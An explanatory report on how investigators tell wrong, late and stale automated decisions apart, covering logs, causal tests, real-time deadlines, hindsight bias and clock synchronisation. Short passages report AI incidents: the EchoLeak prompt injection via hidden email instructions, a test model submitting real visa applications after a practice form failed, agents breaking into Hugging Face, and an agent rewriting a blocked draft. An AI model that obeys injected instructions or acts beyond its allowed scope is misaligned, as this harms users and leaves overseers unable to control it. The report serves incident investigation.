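# Wrong or late: reconstructing automated decisions after an incident, and the records that make it possible

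## What investigators must establish after an automated decision causes harm

Automated decision-making is the use of software to choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. For example, a bank's software may block a payment, a car may apply its brakes, or a cloud platform may shut down a server that looks faulty. When such a system causes harm, or fails to prevent harm that its owners installed it to prevent, investigators have to work out what it did, when, and on what information. This work draws on accident investigation, computer forensics and liability law, and much of it is distinguishing failures that cause the same damage. A *wrong decision* is a choice that differs from what a stated standard, such as the judgment of a competent human, would have required given the information the system had at that moment. A *late action* is a sound choice that took effect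 too late to help, though it could have taken effect in time. A *stale decision* was sound when the system made it but no longer fitted the facts when it took effect.

In a hypothetical case, a thief with a customer's password orders a transfer of £8,000 at 14:00:00. The bank's payment processor sends the money at 14:00:10. The fraud system's block arrives at 14:00:14, and when the customer logs in, the account is frozen and empty.

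At least three histories fit. In the first, the fraud model wrongly approved the transfer within about a second, although the order came from an unfamiliar device and sent money to an account opened that morning, and a slower second check caught it at 14:00:13. In the second, the model decided to block the transfer almost at once, but the action was late because the instruction sat in a queue. In the third, the transfer looked ordinary and approval was reasonable, but the customer reported the stolen password at 14:00:06 and the processor released the money anyway, relying on an outdated approval. The loss and the final state of the account are the same in all three.

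*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines the public information on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories don't include the logs that would show which happened. The paper also describes a customer-support system that normally looks up a buyer's order history but gives generic advice when a cap on requests blocks the lookup. The customer gets a poor answer because the model never received the order history.

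### Six moments

To tell such histories apart, an investigator has to establish when each stage between the event and the response happened. Six moments cover most cases. The table lists them for the history in which the block sat in a queue, assuming that the bank buys fraud checks from one company and payment processing from another.

| Moment | In the payment case | Time | Who logs it |
|---|---|---|---|
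| The event happens | The thief orders the transfer | 14:00:00.0 | Nobody |
| A sensor or data feed registers it | The bank's gateway receives the order | 14:00:00.3 | Bank |
| The information reaches the decider | The fraud vendor's service receives the details | 14:00:00.9 | Fraud vendor |
| The decider chooses | The model selects "block" | 14:00:01.1 | Fraud vendor |
| The system issues the command | The vendor's service sends the block | 14:00:01.2 | Fraud vendor |
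| The command takes effect | The processor freezes the account | 14:00:14.0 | Processor |

*Latency* is the time between two of these moments, and a latency figure means little unless it specifies which two. The vendor could truthfully quote 0.2 seconds, from arrival to choice, while the customer could just as truthfully quote 14 seconds. The *deadline* is the last moment at which a given action could still have prevented or reduced the harm, so each action has its own. A block had to arrive by 14:00:10, but a request to the receiving bank to return the money might have recovered some of it an hour later. The block command went out at 14:00:01.2 and took 12.8 seconds to deliver; delivery in under 8.8 seconds would have kept the money in the account.

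The sequence resembles one that Ezell and colleagues adapt from research on human error, in which a system observes, understands, decides and executes. Failures to observe belong in the early rows of the table, misunderstandings and poor choices belong at the decision, and bad execution comes after it. These categories cover the kind of error but not its timing, which has to come from the logs, so Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep time stamps and identifiers alongside the content.

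The first two moments are often the hardest to establish. Software does not always register the problems it causes or misses. A 2025 analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3 per cent of incidents (cited in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the 2026 paper that cites this analysis, also lists as an open problem how to decide when a single incident begins and ends if harm builds up over weeks or the same fault recurs across many customers.

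Investigators have many more moments to reconstruct when the system is an *AI agent*, which is built on a language model and takes actions through software tools over many steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and then starts again. Every pass through the loop contains all six moments, and the effect of one pass becomes the event that starts the next. If an agent deletes the wrong file at step 40, the cause may be a search result that arrived incomplete at step 6.

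### Logs, trails and records

A *log* is a list of entries that software writes as it runs. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a "chronological record of system activities". Its definition of an *audit trail* is stricter, requiring a record sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events leading to an operation and its result. Many logs do not meet that definition. A *decision record* covers only one decision and stores its inputs, the choice, the software versions, the authority for acting and the times.

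*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of logs that look complete but fail. In the simpler one, an entry shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor knows that something happened but not what. In the other, the log shows that an agent read customer records and sent an email, but omits that a policy check blocked the first draft, the agent rewrote it, and a person approved the second. Without those entries, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way round them.

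They also prove that if a rule depends on a piece of information, such as whether a user gave approval, and the log format has no place for it in any relevant entry, then compliance cannot be determined from the log. Collecting more entries in the same format does not help. The same reasoning applies to time. An investigator with a million entries but no record of when the processor received the block still cannot account for the 12.8 seconds.

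### Why the diagnosis matters

Investigators need to establish whether the decision was wrong or the action was late, because the two have different causes. A wrong decision can come from the model, the data behind it or the rules around it, while a late action can come from queues, networks, approval steps or staffing. For example, if a fraud model approved a thief's transfer, the vendor has to change the model. But if the model correctly rejected the transfer in a fifth of a second and the block took effect too late, retraining the model would waste money.

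A fix aimed at the wrong fault can make the system worse. Reid and colleagues recommend human review before consequential actions, such as purchases above a set value, and they accept that review slows the system down. That delay may be acceptable for a system that chooses badly. In a system that already acts too late, the same review would make more of its sound choices miss their deadlines. Conversely, removing checks to speed up a model with poor judgement makes its bad decisions take effect sooner.

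Out-of-date information needs a different kind of fix. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation with the seller's agent, the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in its access system. The purchasing agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A more capable model with the same information would have done the same. Checking the limit again just before committing would have helped.

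These repairs often fall to different companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual chain, in which a developer builds the model, a deployer builds it into a service, and operators further down may add their own processing. Each firm tends to keep its knowledge of the risks to itself, probably to protect commercial confidentiality, and some risks arise only when the parts interact. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. That seems sensible, but that capacity depends partly on timing, since a firm that received the data after the deadline could not have prevented the harm, however good its model.

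Even when a decision is plainly wrong, several parties may be responsible for it. Companies steer language models with system prompts, which are standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Several companies in a chain may each add their own. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company can see only its own additions. If the model starts treating one group of people unfairly, no company can tell whether its own prompt, another company's or the combination caused it.

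Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object to ending an inquiry with the conclusion that the system acted autonomously. When software deletes a company's live systems, they argue, people designed its training, set its permissions and authorised its deployment. A finding of "wrong decision" therefore leads to questions about those choices, just as "late action" leads to the question of who set up the queue.

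### Who is asking

A safety investigator wants to prevent the next accident, so cares about any change that would have helped, including changes nobody had a duty to make. A bill before the US Congress takes this approach. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, two House members introduced it in November 2026 to create a board inside the federal cybersecurity agency that would investigate cyber and AI incidents. The board would look for root causes and recommend measures, but it would have no enforcement powers and its reviews would not assign liability.

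Courts assign liability, and they may judge the product more than the individual decision. An opinion article in Observer describes a lawsuit by a Florida mother against Character Technologies, which runs a companion chatbot, and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The parties settled in January 2026, so the ruling set no precedent. If other courts take the same approach, a slow approval queue could presumably count as a design defect, just as a badly trained model could. Evidence about timing would then matter mostly for deciding which company pays.

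Regulators check conduct against a rule. Nian and colleagues allow for three verdicts (comply, violate and undecidable), none of which corresponds closely to harm. If a rule requires a bank to screen transfers but sets no time limit, a block applied four seconds after the money has gone may fully comply.

Operators often investigate first because they hold the logs, and they want the system working again. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a recent example. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Outsiders cannot count on such reports because, as Ezell and colleagues observe, developers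 have poor incentives to share some of what they find. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses another 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It objects that the investigations were voluntary and that their limited scope left important questions open.

It is not clear from the official forms which of these purposes they serve. Sidhu and colleagues compare several reporting frameworks and find no agreement on whether a report should support causal analysis, flag cases for someone else to investigate or feed statistics. The European Commission's template asks for start, end and detection dates without formally defining them, so "end" could mean the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped. It is also unclear whether a month and year would be enough, which would be far too imprecise for the payment case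 because it took only 14 seconds.

### Handovers that nobody logs

In the payment case, the fraud vendor's log ends with "block sent" at 14:00:01.2, and the processor's log has "block applied" at 14:00:14.0. The 12.8 seconds between them could have passed in the vendor's outgoing queue, on the network or in the processor's incoming queue. Both logs may be accurate, and each company can use its own to argue that the delay happened elsewhere.

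The Observer article describes a longer, hypothetical chain a few years from now, in which one agent assists with a diagnosis, another writes the prescription, a pharmacy's agent checks and dispenses it, and a drone delivers the wrong medicine. Each system might at best log its own work. No log would show what the diagnostic agent passed to the prescriber, or what the pharmacy received and checked. This concern predates AI agents. *Decision Provenance* (2018) warned that opaque links between systems make it hard to find the component at fault and then the party responsible for it.

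Reid and colleagues call the result a broken attribution chain, in which every organisation logs its own agents but investigators cannot join the records across organisations. Proof of identity does not solve this problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) follows a request from a person to a coordinating program, which splits it among further agents until a software tool changes some data. Every participant may present valid credentials while nothing connects the last action to the task the person approved. The same gap can occur inside a single company, and Nian and colleagues list handovers between agents, retries and approvals among the things that existing tools often miss.

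One remedy is for each party to sign its part of the record cryptographically, so that anyone can verify who vouched for it. Reid and colleagues concede that a signature commits the signer to the account but does not prove that the action took place. In the payment case, a signed time of receipt from the processor would narrow the search to one of the two companies, provided that their clocks agreed. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes a separate record for every handover, listing the producer, the task, the evidence and any unresolved items. The recipient would also have to recheck the evidence when it acts, so the proposal addresses outdated evidence as well as attribution.

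It is doubtful that companies will adopt such records voluntarily. A record that traces a handover also shows who was at fault, as the Observer article notes, and each company in a failed chain has reason to blame the next. The article predicts that large buyers will require these records in their contracts before legislators act. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) is more pessimistic and predicts that the first requirement to cover several industries will probably come only after an incident forces it.

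Reconstruction can fill some of the gap. Nian and colleagues report tests of a method that plants a statistical signature in the text each agent generates, which lets someone with the key work out later which agent wrote which passage. With teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution was 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, against at most 4.2 per cent for the baseline methods. Someone has to plant the signatures before the incident, and they show the order of passages but not the times. Investigators might therefore identify the agent that wrote a bad instruction, but they could not tell from the signatures how long the instruction waited before anything acted on it.

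## How to test whether a decision was wrong, late or out of date

Once an investigator has times for the six moments, the next step is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if one thing had been different. Two versions of this *counterfactual* question distinguish a bad choice from a slow one.

In the timing test, the investigator keeps the choice the same but supposes it was made earlier. If that would have prevented the harm, and the choice was sound on the information available at the time, the action was late. In the choice test, the investigator keeps the timing the same but substitutes the choice that the *comparison standard* would have made. The comparison standard is the decider against which the investigator judges the system: its own specification, a competent human or the best that was feasible. If the substituted choice would have prevented the harm, the decision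 was wrong.

### The tests in symbols

Suppose the system chose action *a* at time *d*, and the action took effect at time *e*. Let *I(d)* be the information the system had, or should have had, at time *d*, and let *S(I)* be the action the comparison standard would choose from information *I*. *D(a)* is the deadline for action *a*, though an action that could never have helped has no deadline. Let *f* be the earliest time the action could have taken effect, given when the information arrived and how fast the equipment works.

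- The action was late if *a* = *S(I(d))* and *f* ≤ *D(a)* < *e*.
- The decision was wrong if *a* ≠ *S(I(d))*. It made the difference to the harm if the standard's choice would still have met its own deadline at time *e*.
- The decision was stale if *a* = *S(I(d))* but *a* ≠ *S(F(e))*, where *F(e)* stands for the facts when the action took effect.

The line on wrong decisions contains two separate findings, that the decision fell short of the standard and that it caused harm. A decision can fall short without causing harm, as when a fraud model approves a fraudulent payment and a second check stops it in time.

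The limit *f* prevents an investigator from moving an action to before the information arrived. Shortening a queue after the decision doesn't change the information available when the decision was made. Moving the decision itself earlier is riskier because the system had less information then, so the investigator has to check that this information already justified the choice.

Every late action is out of date in the trivial sense that it can no longer help, so "stale" is more useful for a decision that a new fact has undermined, whether or not a deadline has passed. The test is to make the choice again, using the comparison standard, just before the action takes effect.

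### A reactor that overheats

In an invented example, a chemical reactor begins to overheat at 0 seconds and will burst at 90. The automatic controller gets a clear reading at 20 seconds, and the equipment takes 10 seconds to respond, so the controller's actions can't take effect before 30 seconds. Opening the relief vent by 70 seconds saves the reactor. Extra coolant works only if it flows by 40 seconds, and slowing the stirrer never works. The standard for comparison is a trained operator, who would open the vent on seeing the 20-second reading because coolant leaves too little margin.

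| What happened | Same choice at 30 s | Vent at the actual time | Vent at 30 s | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vent opens at 85 s | Safe | Bursts (no change) | Safe | Late action |
| Stirrer slows at 55 s | Bursts | Safe | Safe | Wrong decision |
| Coolant flows at 55 s | Safe | Safe | Safe | Wrong decision; either change is enough |
| Coolant flows at 85 s | Safe | Bursts | Safe | Wrong decision, but only the delay mattered |
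| Stirrer slows at 85 s | Bursts | Bursts | Safe | Wrong decision and a delay; only both changes together help |
| Vent opens at 85 s after a first reading at 75 s | Impossible | Bursts (no change) | Impossible | Neither wrong nor late |

The coolant cases are the most likely to mislead. When coolant flowed at 55 seconds, it was 15 seconds too late to work, but a vent would still have worked then. Either faster delivery or choosing the vent would have saved the reactor, so an investigator should report both. When coolant flowed at 85 seconds, the controller had made the same poor choice, but correcting that choice alone would not have saved the reactor.

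If the first reading did not arrive until 75 seconds, no decision could have taken effect before 85 seconds. In that case, the controller was not at fault and the investigator should look at the sensor.

The findings about the same accident also depend on the standard the investigator uses. If the plant's written procedure required operators to try coolant first, and the investigator judged the controller by that procedure, choosing coolant would be sound, but coolant that flowed at 55 seconds would be late.

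A small change to the story produces a stale decision. The controller decides at 20 seconds to open the vent, but the command sits in a queue. At 45 seconds a standby pump restarts and the reactor begins to cool. At 50 seconds a maintenance worker walks into the yard below the outlet, and at 60 seconds the vent opens and burns her. The action was not late, because the vent opened before its 70-second deadline. But an operator who checked conditions again at 60 seconds would have left the vent shut. Opening the vent at 30 seconds would also have spared the worker, because the yard was still empty. The plant's engineers could therefore either shorten the queue or have the system check conditions again before the valve moves.

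### Where the but-for test fails

Both tests rely on what lawyers call *but-for* causation, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A (Halpern, 2015, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*).

The rule does not work for the stirrer that slowed at 85 seconds. Suppose one company wrote the controller and another ran the network that delayed the command. The software company can show that even venting at 85 seconds would not have prevented the burst. The network company can show that slowing the stirrer would not have prevented it at any time. Both are correct, so under the but-for test neither the choice to slow the stirrer nor the delay caused the burst.

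Halpern's forest fire example has the same structure. An arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree. If the forest burns only when both happen, removing either one prevents the fire, so each is a but-for cause, as with the coolant at 55 seconds. But if either would have been enough alone, the forest still burns when only one is removed, as with the stirrer at 85 seconds.

The best-known repair comes from Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, who describe a situation as a set of variables linked by equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable from the values of others, so an investigator can set one variable by hand and work out what follows. There are three versions of their definition, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) adopts the latest, from Halpern's 2015 paper, partly because it is the simplest to state. In that version, a set of facts *X* =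 *x* caused the harm if it meets three conditions:

1. *X* = *x* and the harm both actually happened.
2. There is some other value *x′* such that the harm disappears when *X* changes to *x′*, while some of the other variables (possibly none) stay frozen at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of *X* = *x* meets the first two conditions.

For the stirrer at 85 seconds, changing only the choice or only the time would not have prevented the incident, but changing both would have. The choice and the delay together are therefore the cause, and each is *part of a cause*, so neither company can clear itself by blaming the other.

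Freezing variables matters most when one cause produces an outcome before another can. In Halpern's standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would have broken anyway. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that fact stays frozen and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Freezing facts in the same way does not make Billy's throw a cause.

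Automated systems with backups can produce the same pattern. Suppose two controllers both wrongly order a cooling pump to stop, and the second order reaches a pump that is already off. To blame the first controller, the investigator needs a record of which order stopped the pump. A log that lists only the two orders makes the case look like the forest fire, in which either cause alone was enough. Halpern notes the same flaw in the simplest model of the rock-throwing, which has variables for the throws but none for the hits.

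Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations*, extended the definition to systems in which time matters. They represent a run as alternating actions and delays, either of which can be a cause. In their example, only one of two identical machines may occupy a certain state at a time, and a machine that enters it must stay for exactly three units of time. One enters after one unit and the other after two, so they overlap. Their method finds four separate causes: each machine's failure to wait longer and each machine's entry. The delays correspond to the timing test and the entries to the choice test.

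The plain but-for test doesn't work well for the first machine's entry. If that machine skips its first switch, its next switch puts it into the shared state instead of taking it out, and the overlap still occurs. The but-for test therefore requires a second change, while the Halpern–Pearl method correctly identifies the first entry alone as a cause.

A delay can take infinitely many other values, so no program can try them one by one. Finkbeiner and colleagues instead build a model that covers all of them and check it automatically. Their prototype found causes in reasonable time on several benchmarks. They also prove that a but-for cause exists exactly when some possible run of the system avoids the failure. This agrees with the finding on the late sensor reading, where no run open to the controller avoided the burst. Their method returns an empty cause if the same actions and delays could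 have ended safely with two simultaneous events in the other order. An investigator would then look at how the system orders simultaneous events.

The method needs a formal model of the whole system, which few investigators of a bank or a cloud service will have. They can still apply the same reasoning to logs. For an AI agent, an investigator can repeat the choice test at each step to look for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a successful one.

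These tests still require judgement. Halpern and Pearl note that a causal claim holds only relative to a model, and that two closely related models can disagree about the same event. They see this as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model describes the world better. Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition of causation right. In one of his examples, an assassin poisons a cup only because a bodyguard has already put an antidote in it. Every version of the definition credits the bodyguard with saving the victim. A safety monitor that triggers a fault and then clears it would get the same undeserved credit, unless the investigator also asks what would normally have happened.

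### A correct answer that arrives late

Engineers who build control systems for machinery and aircraft have long treated timing as part of correctness. According to Stankovic and Ramamritham, the correctness of a *real-time system* depends on both its logical result and when it produces that result. On this view, the controller failed when it opened the vent at 85 seconds, just as it would have if it had slowed the stirrer instead.

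A system that is fast on average can still miss deadlines. In his lecture slides *Real-time systems*, Vardanega (2009) quotes the warning in Stankovic's *Misconceptions about real-time computing* (1988) that "real-time computing is not equivalent to fast computing", and adds that a low average response time is not sufficient. Suppose an action has a deadline of 10 seconds. A controller that always responds in 8 seconds never misses it. One that usually responds in 1 second but takes 30 seconds once in every hundred cases has a much better average, but misses one deadline in a hundred. An investigator should therefore find out how long the system took in this case and what response time its designers guaranteed, and give little weight to the advertised average.

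If a decision is judged against a specification that includes deadlines, every late action breaches the specification and could be labelled "wrong" rather than "late". It is better to record which part of the specification the system breached. The real-time definition applies to the system as a whole, but an investigator has to work out which part to repair.

Information can also go out of date before the decision. Stankovic, Son and Hansson discuss real-time databases, where values used together must come from within a set interval of each other. If a program controls a chemical process using temperature and pressure readings from different times, its calculation probably makes no sense. Suppose the reactor's controller combined a current temperature with a pressure from a minute earlier. If both readings had time stamps, a competent operator would have noticed the mismatch, and using them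 was a wrong decision. If neither reading had one, and the controller had no other way to tell, the fault lies in the data feed.

### When waiting is itself a choice

So far the choice and its timing have been treated separately, but a decider that is free to act at any moment is also choosing, at each moment, whether to keep waiting. *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, by Schut and Wooldridge, describes a method by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in which an agent must either deliberate or act at every moment, and compares the expected value of each. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, writes that further computation is pointless if the delay would lose more than the computation is likely to gain, or if the result could not change the choice.

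MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infections, had no such rule. Schut and Wooldridge explain that if a laboratory needed 48 hours to confirm an infection, MYCIN could not decide any sooner. A doctor often has to treat the patient before then, based on early signs of bacterial growth.

*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) turns the comparison into a stopping rule for a medical program called Protos. The method first measures how much an action's value falls as time passes. The *expected value of computation* is the expected value of acting after a little more computation, including the loss from the delay, minus the expected value of acting now. Protos keeps computing while the difference is positive and acts when it reaches zero or below.

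The researchers tested Protos on a patient with very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause was either heart failure, which calls for removing fluid from the body, or low blood volume, which calls for adding it. Either treatment could kill a patient with the other condition. Protos ran for 115 seconds and recommended treating heart failure. The researchers then changed the case so that the patient's blood pressure was lower and the value of treating heart failure fell eight times as fast. Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds. By the researchers' formula, treating the sicker patient at 30 seconds kept about 79 per cent of the treatment's original value, and waiting until 115 seconds would have kept about 40 per cent. A program that took 115 seconds in the urgent case would have recommended the right treatment later than it should have.

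The same arithmetic applies to the reactor. Suppose the reading at 20 seconds leaves a 20 per cent chance that the sensor is faulty and the reactor is fine. Venting ruins a batch worth £50,000, while a burst costs £2 million. If a second sensor will settle the matter at 50 seconds, the controller can wait and still open the vent by 60. The expected cost of waiting is 0.8 × £50,000 = £40,000, against a certain £50,000 for venting now, so waiting saves £10,000 on average. If the second reading arrives only at 65 seconds, the vent cannot open before 75, which is too late. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.8 × £2 million = £1.6 million. If the controller waits for that reading, its mistake is the decision to wait, made at 20 seconds, even though its choice at 65 seconds is right.

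Much delay does not come from choices like this, so a late decision is not always a wrong decision about when to act. In the payment case, the fraud model had no further decision to make during the 12.8 seconds its block took to reach the account.

Some systems also have no way to stop early. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use the term *calculative rationality* for a system that eventually returns the choice that was rational when it began computing. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. If it has no provisional answer before it finishes, it makes little sense to say that it chose to wait, but its designers did choose to build a program that could not finish in time. Russell and Subramanian therefore judge programs by *bounded optimality*, which means doing as well as possible with the computing resources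 available. They apply the standard to the whole program because that is what designers control. The standard defines "the best that was feasible" exactly, but calculating it is practical only for fairly simple systems.

The labels "wrong" and "late" need a named decider, because other people's choices can also cause delay. People chose the queue, the network and the number of staff on duty, but they did so months earlier, on different information, and often worked for a different company. If the named decider could have acted before the deadline and already had enough information to prefer acting to waiting, it made a wrong decision about when to act. If it made a sound choice and sent it in good time, but something else delayed the action, the action was late. A delay that designers deliberately built into the software, as in the automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona,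 in 2018, traces back to the designers' choice.

A stopping rule can also be faulty when the program follows it perfectly. Protos looked only one step ahead. Horvitz and Rutledge saw that such a rule could favor more computation several times in a row while the expected value of the program's eventual action kept falling. They also found cases in which making a patient's condition more urgent made the program compute for longer. An investigator who checked each pause separately would approve them all and miss the fault in the rule.

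### Judging without hindsight

An investigator may use everything learned since the accident to establish the harm and the deadline, even though nobody knew at the time that the vent had to open by 70 seconds. But when judging whether the choice was sound, the investigator should consider only the information that the system had, or should have had. Russell and Subramanian explain that even perfect rationality requires only the best choice given the agent's own beliefs, not omniscience.

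People find this separation difficult. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of experiments from 1975, reports that people who were told how an event had turned out judged that outcome more likely than people who had not been told. They also changed their minds about which facts had been relevant. This happened even when the reported outcome was false, and most did not notice the effect. In further experiments, participants overestimated what they would have known without being told, and what other people had known. AHRQ PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, also calls the effect "creeping determinism".

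Attempts to repeat these particular experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks such attempts, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. Seda and colleagues reported in 2025 that the original result had low replicability. The size of the bias in a real investigation is therefore uncertain, but precautions against it take little effort.

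In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff writes that a study of Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his work. People blamed the naval commander for missing warnings that had been buried in noise before the attack. An investigator reading the log of an automated decision can make the same mistake, by finding the one entry that predicted the accident and overlooking the thousands of similar entries that led to nothing. Fischhoff also distinguishes this bias from what people learn by knowing the outcome. An investigator may learn from the burst that a certain vibration means trouble, and the plant should use that knowledge from now on, but it was not available to the controller.

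To reduce the outcome's influence on assessors, the investigator can give them only the inputs that had arrived by the decision time, mix the case with similar ones that ended well, and ask for their choice before telling them the outcome. Telling them to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough, because Fischhoff found that people do not notice its influence. If the decision is compared with what a competent human would have done, the investigator also has to allow for the time that person would have needed, using measured response times.

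The words "should have had" prevent the opposite mistake of excusing a system because it never checked. The purchasing agent that closed a deal above its corrected spending limit did not have the new limit, but the limit was in the company's access system. If the standard requires a check just before committing money, the agent should have had the new limit, and closing the deal was wrong. If the standard allows a single check at the start, the decision was out of date. Investigators should decide which standard applies before they know which result it would give.

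## Clocks, time stamps and the order of events

The tests for late and stale decisions compare two times, which often come from different machines. In the payment case, the fraud vendor logged the block as sent at 14:00:01.2, and it reached the account 12.8 seconds later, but that delay is accurate only if the vendor's and the processor's clocks were both right. If the vendor's clock was 10 seconds slow, the vendor actually sent the block at 14:00:11.2, after the money had gone, and even instant delivery would not have stopped the payment.

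The slow clock would also have affected the vendor's record of when the payment details arrived. They would have arrived at 14:00:10.9, although the bank received the order at 14:00:00.3. The long delay now falls between the bank and the vendor instead of between the vendor and the processor. The total from the bank's receipt to the freeze is still 13.7 seconds, because it doesn't depend on the vendor's clock. The finding that the freeze came 4 seconds after the payment also stands, since the processor logged both. A clock error in the middle of a chain can therefore change which company appears responsible for a delay without changing the total.

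### How machines set their clocks

A computer keeps time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal, whose rate varies slightly with temperature and age. If the crystal runs 20 parts per million fast, which is ordinary for cheap hardware, the clock gains about 1.7 seconds a day. The difference between a machine's clock and a reference time is called the *clock offset*. The usual reference is Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international standard from which countries set their local time.

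Configuration mistakes can cause much larger offsets. GPS time runs 18 seconds ahead of UTC because it leaves out the leap seconds that UTC has added since 1980. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which sets clock rules for EU trading firms, lets them take UTC from a satellite system only if they remove any offset from the time stamp. If a recorder skipped this correction, its time stamps would be wrong by more than the whole payment case lasted.

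The most common way to correct a clock over a network is the *Network Time Protocol* (NTP). A machine sends a request to a time server and gets a reply, which produces four times:

- *t*₁, when the machine sends the request, by its own clock
- *t*₂, when the server receives the request, by the server's clock
- *t*₃, when the server sends the reply, by the server's clock
- *t*₄, when the machine receives the reply, by its own clock

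The machine estimates how far the server's clock is ahead of its own as ((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2. The messages' total travel time is (*t*₄ − *t*₁) − (*t*₃ − *t*₂).

Suppose the machine's clock is 30 milliseconds slow, each message takes 10 milliseconds, and the server takes 2 milliseconds to answer. By their own clocks, the machine sends its request at 0, the server receives it at 40 and replies at 42, and the machine gets the reply at 22. The estimated offset is (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 milliseconds, which is correct.

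The estimate is correct only if both messages take equally long. If the request took 18 milliseconds and the reply took 2, the four times would be 0, 48, 50 and 22, and the estimate would be 38 milliseconds. The total travel time is 20 milliseconds in both cases, so an investigator cannot detect the 8-millisecond error from the exchange. But the error cannot exceed half the travel time, so a log of each estimated offset and its travel time is much more informative than a status line reading "synchronised".

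The *Precision Time Protocol* (PTP) uses arithmetic similar to NTP's but excludes much of the unpredictable delay from the calculation. Network hardware timestamps each message as it passes the port, so time spent waiting for software is not counted. Switches that support PTP also measure how long they hold each message. On a well-built local network, PTP can keep clocks within a microsecond of each other, whereas NTP typically keeps them within milliseconds, or tens of milliseconds over the public internet. PTP still assumes that the cables and remaining equipment delay messages equally in both directions.

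### Measuring a duration on one clock

Correcting a clock can spoil a measurement in progress. NTP software removes small errors by running the clock slightly fast or slow, but it may remove a large one by making the clock jump. If a fraud model takes 150 milliseconds to decide and the clock jumps back 200 milliseconds while it is running, the log will show a decision time of −50 milliseconds. A forward jump of the same size gives 350 milliseconds, which is worse for the investigator because it looks plausible.

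Software should therefore measure durations on a *monotonic clock*, which is unaffected by such jumps and never steps backwards. It counts up from an arbitrary point, often the moment the machine started. Its rate may still be slightly off, but an error of 20 parts per million amounts to only about a quarter of a millisecond over 12.8 seconds. Crash recorders in cars similarly time their samples from the moment of impact rather than by the time of day.

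A monotonic clock's reading can't be compared with one from another machine, and the count starts again after a restart. On some operating systems, the count also pauses while the machine sleeps. A useful log entry therefore has both a monotonic reading, for measuring durations, and the time of day, for matching the entry with other companies' records.

Two companies can settle some disputes using their own monotonic clocks, even if the clocks aren't synchronised. Suppose the fraud vendor measures 12.9 seconds from sending the block to receiving the processor's confirmation, and the processor measures 12.6 seconds from receiving the block to sending that confirmation. Each duration comes from a single clock. The network can account for only the remaining 0.3 seconds, so the processor held the block for nearly all of the delay. The method needs a confirmation message and a shared payment identifier,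 which both companies have to set up beforehand.

### When two time stamps prove an order

Suppose machine 1 stamps event A with time *t*<sub>A</sub> and machine 2 stamps event B with time *t*<sub>B</sub>. Each clock is within a known error of UTC, *ε*₁ for the first and *ε*₂ for the second. The true gap from A to B then lies between

(*t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>) − (*ε*₁ + *ε*₂) and (*t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>) + (*ε*₁ + *ε*₂).

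An investigator can be sure that event A came before event B only if the gap between their time stamps, *t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>, is greater than the sum of the two clocks' maximum errors, *ε*₁ + *ε*₂. For example, if B's stamp is 60 milliseconds after A's and each clock is within 50 milliseconds of UTC, the true gap is anywhere from −40 to 160 milliseconds, so B may have come first.

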